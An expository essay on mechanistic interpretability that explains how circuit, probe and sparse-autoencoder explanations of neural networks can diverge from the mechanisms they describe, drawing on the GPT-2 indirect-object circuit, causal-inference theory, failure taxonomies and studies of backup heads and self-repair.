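# How explanations of neural networks diverge from the mechanisms that produce their behaviour

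## What it means for an explanation to match a mechanism

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic training process gradually adjusts those numbers until the outputs come out right. Developers write the training process and choose the network's general layout, but they don't write the steps the finished network follows to turn an input into an output. In almost all cases they don't understand those steps either, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

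Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover a network's mechanisms by studying its parts and the numbers that pass between them. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe its target as the "functional organisation" of the trained system, meaning the organised activities of the parts that matter to what the system does. They stress that this is the structure that emerged in training. The layout that the programmers specified is already known and explains very little.

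An explanation of a neural network is an account simpler than the network itself, such as a diagram of a few connected parts, a label for one of them, a short algorithm or a sentence of English. The mechanism is the internal computation that actually produces a given behaviour on a given range of inputs. An explanation can predict the behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A person would guess that the network adds digits and carries. It had instead learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which in effect turns each number into angles and combines the rotations. Someone who believed it was carrying digits would have predicted every sum correctly but misunderstood how the network computed it.

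### From text to prediction

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text and produces a probability for every word that might come next. It first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 768 numbers.

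At each position in the text, this list is the opening balance of a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer of the network reads the sum, computes a new list of the same length and adds it on. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

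where $h_0$ is the starting list and the other terms are the contributions of the two kinds of component in each layer.

The attention component moves information between positions using several attention heads that run in parallel. At a given position, a head compares a list of numbers called a query with another list, called a key, at that position and each earlier one. It turns the matches into weights that add up to one, then combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A head that puts most of its weight on a word "attends to" that word. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the information at each position separately, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen in these blocks. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and a name like "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

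After the last layer, the network converts the running sum at the final position into a score for every token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Because each component adds to the running sum, each logit can be split into contributions from individual components, apart from a rescaling step. We can therefore measure how much one head directly contributed to the score of one token. This measurement leaves out the head's indirect effects, which come from changing the inputs to later heads.

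### The tools

A probe is the simplest tool for reading activations, the numbers that a component produces on a particular input. A researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property of the text from the activations, such as which of two names appeared twice. If the classifier does well on new texts, the activations contain information about that property, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

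Probes find only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders start from the activations instead. The difficulty they address is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Training minimises

$$\| h - \hat{h} \|^2 + \lambda \| z \|_1$$

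where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active, and $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most features at zero. People, or other language models, then look at the texts on which a feature fires and give it a label.

The remaining tools change the network's computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what stops working. The researcher has to replace it with some value. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the usual level of activity, so many experimenters use an average. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it produced on a different input. If the output shifts towards the answer for that other input, the component carried information that affected the output.

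Researchers use such experiments to propose a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they think carries out a behaviour. They usually test the circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains.

### The name-mover heads

The best-known circuit in a language model concerns indirect object identification. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1. The task is still used as a benchmark, though results depend on the prompts and the scoring.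 *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on its own run of the task.

The task can be solved in three steps: finding the names in the sentence, striking out any that occur twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues set out to show that parts of the network correspond to these steps.

They worked backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with the one it would have made if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. For most heads, this made little difference. Replacing the contribution of 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply cut the preference for "Mary", while replacing that of either of two other heads increased it.

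Wang and colleagues then examined what those three heads do. On average, the heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Across 500 samples, the more a head attended to a name, the more it pushed the output towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81. The researchers also calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The three heads seem to attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them name-mover heads.

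Tracing further back, Wang and colleagues found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that lower the name movers' attention to the repeated name, John, directing them to Mary instead. These S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") rely on earlier heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that can stand in for the name movers.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The name-mover explanation is satisfying because each step makes sense and the whole is easy to follow, but these qualities are not evidence that it is correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw the distinction that most of the field now uses between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process.

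They illustrate the gap with an invented explanation system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied. When the model's answer is right, the system highlights random content words. When the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas, and they would make better decisions with the system than without it. Yet every single explanation would be false. So a gain in users' performance doesn't establish faithfulness, and neither does a panel of people who find the explanations sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can't measure faithfulness at all: if people already knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need the explanation. They worry most about cases such as a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing and false account of the reasons.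 (Whether a useful explanation has to be faithful is a dispute of its own.)

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and will differ from what the model does on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and prefer to assess how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs.

For circuits there is a standard way to put a number on this. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their 26 heads, replacing each removed head's activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This deletes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. With $F(M)$ for the average logit gap of the whole model and $F(C)$ for that of the circuit, they found

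$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

which is 13% of the full model's 3.56. The circuit therefore reaches 87% of the model's performance.

That is a good score, but it compares two averages of outputs. A circuit could match the average while being too high on some sentences and too low on others. Even if it matched the model on every sentence, the steps in between could differ, as with the carrying theory of modular addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore separate two properties. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate values it assigns at each layer match the model's activations. The second standard is much harder to meet, because the explanation must be detailed enough to assign those values, but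 it is closer to what people usually mean when they say they know how something works.

### Three kinds of question about one head

Claims about a component's role are claims about cause and effect, and they vary in strength. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of the modern theory of causal inference, sorts causal questions into a ladder of three rungs. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) he names them association, intervention and counterfactual. That customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss is an association. What would happen to sales if the shop doubled the price is a question about an intervention. A counterfactual looks back at something that has already happened and asks how it would have gone otherwise. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to the insides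 of language models. Here is one question from each rung about name-mover head 9.9:

1. **Association.** Across many sentences, does the attention that head 9.9 pays to a name rise and fall with the model's preference for that name?
2. **Intervention.** If a researcher ablates head 9.9, how far does the average preference for the correct name fall?
3. **Counterfactual.** The model completed one particular sentence with "John", which was wrong. Would it have produced "Mary" if head 9.9 had attended to Mary?

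Answering "yes" to the first question doesn't settle the second. Another head could be directed by the same S-inhibition heads and attend to Mary every time, but produce output that no later part of the network uses. Its attention would predict the answer very well, but ablating it would change nothing. The association would be real because the earlier heads would influence both the head's attention and the answer. More observational data wouldn't help. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without further assumptions, the full distribution of what one can observe never determines all the effects of intervening.

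The step from the second question to the third fails for a different reason. Ablation results are usually averages. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the number of correct answers on 100 sentences from 90 to 80. The ablation may have made ten correct answers wrong, or it may have made twenty wrong and corrected the ten that were wrong before. The average is the same in both cases, so it can't show what the head did on any one sentence. It also can't show what the head does on other types of sentence. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about those activations under the conditions tested. It does not show that they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist when someone tries a new way of getting round the refusal.

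*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states the standard result that knowledge from one rung of the ladder can answer questions on the rung below but generally not on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues report that papers repeatedly break this rule. In a typical case, a label for a sparse-autoencoder feature correctly predicts which texts will activate the feature, and readers take this association as a finding about what the feature represents in the network.

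Neural networks, however, are unusually good subjects for the third kind of question. Anyone with access to the model can rerun the failed sentence with head 9.9's attention forced onto Mary, whereas nobody can rerun a patient's life without the drug. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* notes that in a fully deterministic causal model the facts about interventions determine the counterfactuals, and a single pass through a fixed network on a fixed prompt is deterministic. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) makes a stronger claim about the model as a whole, that all three rungs yield the same probabilities when one conditions only on the starting variable, though it warns that they still mean different things.

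Joshi and colleagues nevertheless call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". I think the two positions are compatible once the counterfactual is stated explicitly.

We can rerun a model on the same sentence with specified activations changed and see how the output changes. But this doesn't tell us whether the model would have complied if it had represented the request as harmless, because nobody knows which change to the activations would make that difference and no other. Most claims about features and concepts have the same problem.

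### Leaving detail out and getting it wrong

The three-step account of the name task leaves out heads, layers and matrices, but a description of an algorithm can be true while omitting nearly everything about its implementation. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: the goal of the computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these levels to neural networks and observe that the lowest is already fully known, since it consists of matrix multiplications. An explanation is useful because it leaves out most of that detail.

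An explanation can be coarse without being false, as long as it is correct on the questions it is meant to answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to make this distinction precise. It treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model used in place of the network to answer a chosen set of causal questions. To assess a surrogate, a researcher has to specify the questions, the form that explanations may take (such as circuits or linear probes), and a measure of how far the surrogate's answers are from the network's. An explanation diverges from the mechanism when it gives wrong answers to the specified questions, whereas leaving other questions unanswered is abstraction.

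In the name task, the explanation "strike out the repeated name" leaves open how the network marks that name. It could pass along the name itself (avoid "John") or its location (avoid the fourth word). Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of the heads that detect repetition. They compared the resulting drop in preference for the right name with the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different location signal produced at least 88% of that drop. When the patched outputs came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place, the figure was less than 8%. The signal at this stage of the circuit is therefore almost entirely about location.

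The three-step account is still true given this result, because it doesn't specify whether the early heads pass on the name or its location. It becomes false if we add that the early heads pass on the word "John" and the later ones avoid that word. This version is just as easy to believe and predicts the same completions on ordinary sentences, but it implies that changing the name should matter and changing the location shouldn't, and the experiment showed the opposite.

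The same test applies to the scope of a claim. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in all their main experiments, and they report that the model can't do the task if they knock out every MLP after the first layer. "These 26 heads perform the task" is therefore a claim about heads in a network whose MLPs are intact. Anyone who uses it to predict what the 26 heads would do on their own will get the wrong answer, though Wang and colleagues never claimed to have settled that question.

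## How the failures have been classified

Believing that a network carries digits when it actually combines rotations is a mistake about the algorithm. Expecting the 26 heads of the name circuit to work without their MLPs is a different mistake, because it applies a sound finding outside the setting where it was tested. Researchers who have classified such failures mostly agree on what can go wrong, but some sort them by statistical cause, others by the claim someone makes, and others by the part of the explaining process that broke down.

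### A claim about sentiment

Suppose a researcher feeds film reviews to a language model, trains a probe on the activations at layer 8, and finds that the probe classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable much more accurately than chance. The researcher reports that layer 8 represents sentiment.

Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran nearly this experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained a probe on each layer, using 1,000 sentences from a collection of IMDb reviews. Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin. They then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, 100 times over, and trained the same probes on these networks, which had learned nothing. No layer of the trained network did better than the random ones by more than chance could explain, although its advantage grew towards the later layers. (The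 title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a brain scan found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.)

This is probably because even a random network gives each word its own list of numbers. A probe can learn that the numbers for "dreadful" go with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing. The probe is accurate, but its accuracy is poor evidence for the researcher's claim. The classifications differ in how they describe this fault.

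### By statistical cause

Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as an estimate, like a figure from an opinion poll, and ask how it can go wrong. Their comparison between a surrogate's answers and the network's gives the error of an explanation $e$:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big) \right]$$

where $\mu$ is the chosen mix of questions, $q(N)$ and $S_e(q)$ are the network's and the explanation's answers to a question $q$, and $D$ is the distance between them. They distinguish four kinds of failure:

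1. **Estimation error.** Researchers have limited data, so the explanation with the lowest measured error may not have the lowest true error. With another 1,000 reviews, layer 9 might have come out ahead.
2. **Misspecification.** Every explanation of the permitted type has a high error. If the network encodes sentiment along a curve, no linear probe will capture it well.
3. **Non-identifiability.** Several explanations tie for the lowest error, and more data of the same type won't separate them.
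4. **Mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim.** The error is low, but on a different question. Probe accuracy measures how well an outsider can read sentiment from layer 8, whereas "represents" suggests that the network makes some use of it.

Non-identifiability has two sources, which need different remedies. One is underspecification, where the permitted explanations are so flexible that many of them fit. For example, a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers may be able to separate the same reviews in many ways. The main remedy is to allow only simpler probes.

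In overdetermination, the ambiguity comes from the network. Suppose it stores sentiment in two places, and either is enough for a correct output. An explanation that names either place alone will reproduce the output perfectly. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. The researcher has to run more tests, such as setting one place to "favourable" while the network reads a hostile review. If the output changes, that contradicts the explanation that names only the other place, which predicts no change.

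Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the common root of the field's false discoveries. One objection is that each failure belongs to a particular method and that better methods will fix it. Their answer is that many of the fixes so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are standard statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one case at a time. This is a fair answer, but "common root" is an overstatement. The sentiment result looks more like a mismatch, because accuracy above guessing has one correct value for each layer of BERT but doesn't measure what the network learned.

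### By the claim

Joshi and colleagues concentrate on mismatches and divide them more finely. They list seven gaps, each a step from what the evidence supports to what the wording of a claim implies. All seven can arise in work on sentiment:

| Gap | What the evidence supports | What the claim adds |
|---|---|---|
| Existence to uniqueness | One circuit reproduces the model's verdicts on reviews | It is the only circuit that does |
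| Correlation to causation | Activity in layer 8 rises and falls with the verdict | The activity causes the verdict |
| Decodability to use | A probe can read sentiment from layer 8 | The model computes with that information |
| Local sensitivity to global role | Changing layer 8 alters verdicts on the reviews tested | It would do so for any text |
| Subspace to direction | One direction in layer 8 predicts sentiment best | The model encodes sentiment along that direction alone |
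| Sufficiency to necessity | Patching layer 8 is enough to reverse a verdict | The model can't reach its verdict without layer 8 |
| Low loss to identifiability | A sparse autoencoder with low error has a "sentiment" feature | The feature is one of the model's own units |

Two problems, often in combination, produce these gaps. One is relying on evidence from too low a rung of Pearl's ladder, such as a correlation used to support a causal claim. The other, which Joshi and colleagues call an identification gap, remains even when the evidence is of the right type. Suppose all the favourable reviews in a dataset are of comedies and all the hostile ones are of horror films. A researcher who swaps activations between the two groups will see the model's verdicts change, but can't tell whether the swap transferred information about sentiment or about topic.

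Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. This result depends on giving verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" their causal meaning, and some authors may use them only out of habit.

### By the part that broke down

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) considers a more everyday situation, in which software gives someone a reason for a prediction. It sorts failures by whether the system or the user's interpretation is at fault.

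On the system's side, an explanation can be misleading because the prediction is wrong or because the explanation doesn't match the model. Contradictions can also occur within one explanation, between explanations of similar cases, or between the explanations two methods give for the same case. These contradictions aren't always faults. For example, explanations of two similar reviews may differ sharply because the model treats the reviews differently.

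The user-specific failures can occur even when the explanation is faithful. Someone who asks why the model marked a particular review as hostile gets the wrong type of answer if they are told about layer 8. An expert may reject an explanation because it conflicts with what they already know. Cognitive biases can also lead people to draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support. Making explanations clearer won't necessarily prevent this. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants who understood an explanation's stated content well were more likely to misread what it left unspecified.

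All three classifications cover the main fault in the sentiment claim, which is the inference from what a probe can decode to what the network uses. This fault is a mismatch in Méloux and colleagues' classification and the gap between decodability and use in Joshi and colleagues'. In Bove and colleagues' typology, its class depends on who made the inference. If the researcher wrote that the model relies on layer 8, the explanation was unfaithful. If the researcher reported only the probe's accuracy and a reader inferred the rest, the failure was in the reader's inference.

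The classifications differ more in what they leave out. Méloux and colleagues class an unlucky sample of reviews as estimation error, and Bove and colleagues would probably class it as instability. None of the seven gaps covers it, because each starts from a correct measurement. Only the 2024 typology deals with misunderstandings by users, but it puts most of the failures that matter in mechanistic interpretability in one category, the unfaithful explanation. Bove and colleagues also count methods defined by a fixed formula, such as those based on gradients, as faithful by design. This is too generous, because a formula can be computed without error and still not answer the user's question about the mechanism. The other two classifications account for this failure better.

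Failures can also be classified by method. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists what each technique assumes. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. Such a list is useful to a researcher who has already chosen a technique, but it puts similar failures under different headings. Lin and Liu checked ten papers and found that none had a section stating these assumptions. Five treated a good validation score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify doing so. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the figures don't show how common the practice is.

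Other schemes cover only the labels that people or language models attach to neurons and features. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) groups most bad labels into two types: too generic, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs, and too specific, such as "black cat" for one that responds to all cats. *DECODE* (2026) has its users sort failed labels by cause, according to whether the feature's activations had no clear pattern or the label missed the syntax or the context.

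### Six categories and the questions between them

The most useful distinctions for a network's internals draw on all of these schemes. Redundancy, for instance, is worth separating from other kinds of non-identifiability because it needs a different remedy. Six categories cover most of the known cases, and a question distinguishes each category from the next.

1. **Redundancy.** Several parts of the network can each produce the behaviour, but the explanation names only one. *Could the rival explanations all be true together?* If layers 5 and 8 can each supply the sentiment, they could, and a better explanation would name both layers.
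2. **Non-identifiability.** The rivals contradict each other, yet the evidence fits them equally well, as with sentiment and topic in the comedy reviews. *Can a researcher change one candidate without changing the other?* If so, and the verdict follows topic while ignoring sentiment, the ambiguity is gone and sentiment was a spurious correlate.
3. **Spurious correlates.** The explanation names something that varies with the real cause but doesn't itself affect the behaviour. *Does the evidence come from observation alone?* If it does, a spurious correlate is the main worry. If a researcher has changed the named item and seen an effect, the worry is about the intervention.
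4. **Misleading interventions.** The researcher's change produces an effect by a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Does the network use the same route on ordinary inputs, when nobody interferes?* If it does, the mechanism is real, and what remains is to find out how much it covers.
5. **Incompleteness and limited scope.** The explanation is correct for part of the computation, or for the film reviews used to find it, but fails elsewhere. *Does the explanation contain details on which no test has any bearing?* Those details belong to the last category.
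6. **Narrative overfitting.** Someone has fitted a coherent story to findings already in hand, with more detail than any test supports.

Estimation error isn't on the list because it can contribute to any of the six. A user's misunderstanding is also separate, since users can misunderstand even an explanation that matches the mechanism perfectly. Explanations written by language models can fail in all of these ways.

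"Narrative overfitting" has no settled definition in the literature. In machine learning, overfitting means matching the training data so closely that performance on new data suffers, and the phrase applies the same idea to stories. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) gives a related warning that "minimal circuit stories", in which a few components supposedly carry out a task, can mislead when key checks are missing. The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* criticises the habit of studying only the finished network, arguing that it is hard to tell "a pleasing story from a useful analysis" without knowing how a system developed.

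*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns verbal descriptions of activations, gives the usable criterion that a check must be able to refute the explanation. Suppose the researcher adds that layer 8 forms an overall judgement after earlier layers have weighed the individual words. This may be true, but the probe on layer 8 could have scored just as well if it were false, so the experiment does not support the added detail, however well it fits.

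One explanation can fall into several of these categories. A probe might pick up word choice, work only on film reviews, and be presented in a paper as showing where the model's output is determined. It would then be a spurious correlate, a finding of limited scope and an overfitted narrative, and correcting any one of these problems would leave the other two. In a simpler case from Barez and colleagues, a circuit that is sufficient on the test examples may still miss both redundant pathways and unusual inputs. Bove and colleagues point out that such combinations make it hard to trace a failure to its origin.

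A classification may also give several names to one fault. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) divides the failures of explanations written by language models into three modes, but presents the division as a hypothesis. The proposed test, which nobody has run yet, is to make a single change to the set-up and measure how often each failure then occurs. If all three rates rose and fell together, that would be a reason to suspect a shared cause.

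## Redundancy: when several parts can produce the same behaviour

An effect is overdetermined when two or more causes are each sufficient for it. If two lamps light a room and either is bright enough to read by, switching one off won't stop anyone reading. Someone who tested the lamps by switching them off one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

A network can also keep working after it loses a component, even if its behaviour was not overdetermined. It may have a dormant backup, a part that does the job only when the usual part is missing. Or the component may have been working against an opposing influence that weakens once the component is gone. When a heater breaks in a room with the air conditioning on, the air conditioner has less heat to remove, so the room cools less than the heater's power would suggest, although nothing has taken over the heating.

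In all of these cases, ablating one component does less damage than we would expect from its contribution. The correct explanation differs between cases, however, and much recent work on redundancy is an attempt to find out which one applies.

### Two pathways and three perfect circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a minimal case of overdetermination. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 with probability $p$. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either of them is 1:

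$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

The output therefore always equals the input. A circuit here is any subset of the internal parts: {A}, {B}, {A, B} or the empty set. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every internal part outside it to 0 and measures how often the output differs from the full network's.

Keeping only A means setting B to 0. The output is then A, which equals X, so the circuit {A} makes no errors. The same goes for {B}. The circuit {A, B} also makes no errors, because it removes nothing. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1, so its error is $p$.

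The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} tie. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only one that describes the whole network, and still leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B does not change the network, so any preference that treats the two parts alike will rate {A} and {B} equally.

Setting A and B separately settles the matter. If the researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit {B} doesn't contain A, so it predicts that nothing will change, and it is wrong whenever X is 0. Forcing B to 1 refutes {A} in the same way. The errors for every possible setting follow from the definitions:

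| What the researcher sets | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | $p$ |
| A to 1 | 0 | $1-p$ | 0 | 1 |
| A to 0 | $p$ | 0 | 0 | $p$ |
| B to 1 | $1-p$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B to 0 | 0 | $p$ | 0 | $p$ |

Only {A, B} has no errors in any row. The last row shows that a reasonable check can easily mislead. Suppose a researcher who has settled on {A} ablates B to check that it isn't involved. The output doesn't change, as {A} predicts, so the researcher becomes more confident in an explanation that leaves out half the mechanism. Ablating A would have exposed the mistake.

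This case is easy because we know where both pathways are. A large network may have hundreds of candidate pathways, and a pathway may matter only on certain inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding interventions to distinguish between the candidates is an open problem. Until someone finds them, it recommends reporting all the circuits that fit the evidence equally well instead of picking one.

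### Telling the arrangements apart

Two further experiments distinguish overdetermination from a dormant backup and from standing opposition. One is to remove A while freezing the second part, which means holding it at the output it had in the intact network so that it can't respond to the loss. The other is to remove both parts.

Suppose the output is 1 in each arrangement. In the case of standing opposition, A adds 1, the second part subtracts 0.7 of whatever A adds, and the rest of the network supplies 0.7. The results would be:

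| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove A and freeze the second part | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dormant backup | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing opposition | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

When A is removed, freezing the second part does no harm under overdetermination, because that part was already doing enough to sustain the output. Freezing does harm in the other two arrangements, where the output holds up only because the second part changes. Removing both parts distinguishes these two arrangements, because the output needs a backup once A is gone but does not need an opponent.

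Real networks rarely give results this clean, and several of these arrangements can occur together.

### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and self-repair

Wang and colleagues first reported this problem in 2022, while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John. When they ablated the three name-mover heads, the model still preferred the right name. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had begun to copy it. The two heads that normally push against the right name were also pushing less hard, which suggests that reduced opposition, as well as backup, helped preserve the behaviour.

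McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They gave it factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's top-ranked next word. They then replaced that output with one from another prompt and measured how far the score fell.

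For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the score of the preferred word by less than the layer's direct contribution. The fall should have been at least that large, because ablation removes the contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute more, while other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the preferred word's score, lowered it less.

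McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they note that the compensation is only partial. They were surprised to find it in this model. Some training methods randomly switch off parts of a network, which would encourage backups to develop, but this model's training used no such method.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

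$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head was contributing 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found some self-repair for many later heads in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of text, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Removing a head sometimes even improved the output. They also found self-repair for heads in the last layer, where no later head or MLP could have responded.

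The cause was the rescaling step before the output. The network divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything that remains is scaled up. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after ablation, the change in the score is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

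Suppose the score was 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale has produced 0.19 of apparent repair, though no other component has taken over the head's role. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. They traced another part to small groups of MLP neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote, and erase less when there is less to erase. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

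### Conditional co-ablation

In those studies, researchers removed one part of a network and checked how the others changed. Gong, Lu and colleagues made this a systematic search for backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). They returned to the name task in GPT-2 small, where the intact model scored the right name 2.57 logits above the wrong one. The three name-mover heads directly supplied 2.52 logits of that margin, but removing all three lowered it by only 0.28.

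Gong and colleagues rank every other head by how much more it matters once the name movers have gone. If $S$ is now the set of heads already removed, the score of a candidate head $u$ is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z_0$ is the list of logits from the intact model, and a subscript on $z$ lists the ablated heads. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigned high probability. The first term is the effect of ablating $u$ when the name movers are absent, and the second is the effect when they are present. A head scores zero if ablating it has the same effect in both conditions, however large that effect is.

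They prove that no score based on one head at a time in the intact model could always do this job. In their construction, a signal pushes the output in a certain direction by the amount

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are absent, and $b$ is the activity of a backup. With the primary heads present, the second term vanishes. Changing $b$ then has no effect, so the backup looks exactly like a head with no connection to the task. With them absent, the backup supplies the entire signal.

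GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the three name movers, and Wang and colleagues list eight of them as backups. Gong and colleagues measured how well each method ranked those eight above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the standard attribution methods, which estimate each head's importance in the intact model. But only four of the eight backups were among conditional co-ablation's top eight heads.

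Gong and colleagues also tested whether any sufficiently harmful ablation would expose the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. Removing these instead gave an average score of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Rescaling didn't explain the result either, since the score rose to 0.983 when they fixed the divisors at their original values.

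The theorem about perfectly dormant backups is correct, but the backups in GPT-2 small can be found without removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers, without ablating anything, and this ranking scored 0.93. The comparison between 0.941 and 0.665 therefore makes the backups seem better hidden than they are.

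The eight backups aren't fully dormant either. Together they contributed 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the ablation. Freezing them at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57 logits, which simple overdetermination wouldn't predict. Ablating the backups together with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest, so the backups can't be mere opponents.

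In the same measurements, the backups account for only about half of the compensation among heads, so an explanation of the repair that covers only the backups is incomplete. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11, while the contribution of the other 133 heads, including the two that push against the right name, rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to +0.39.

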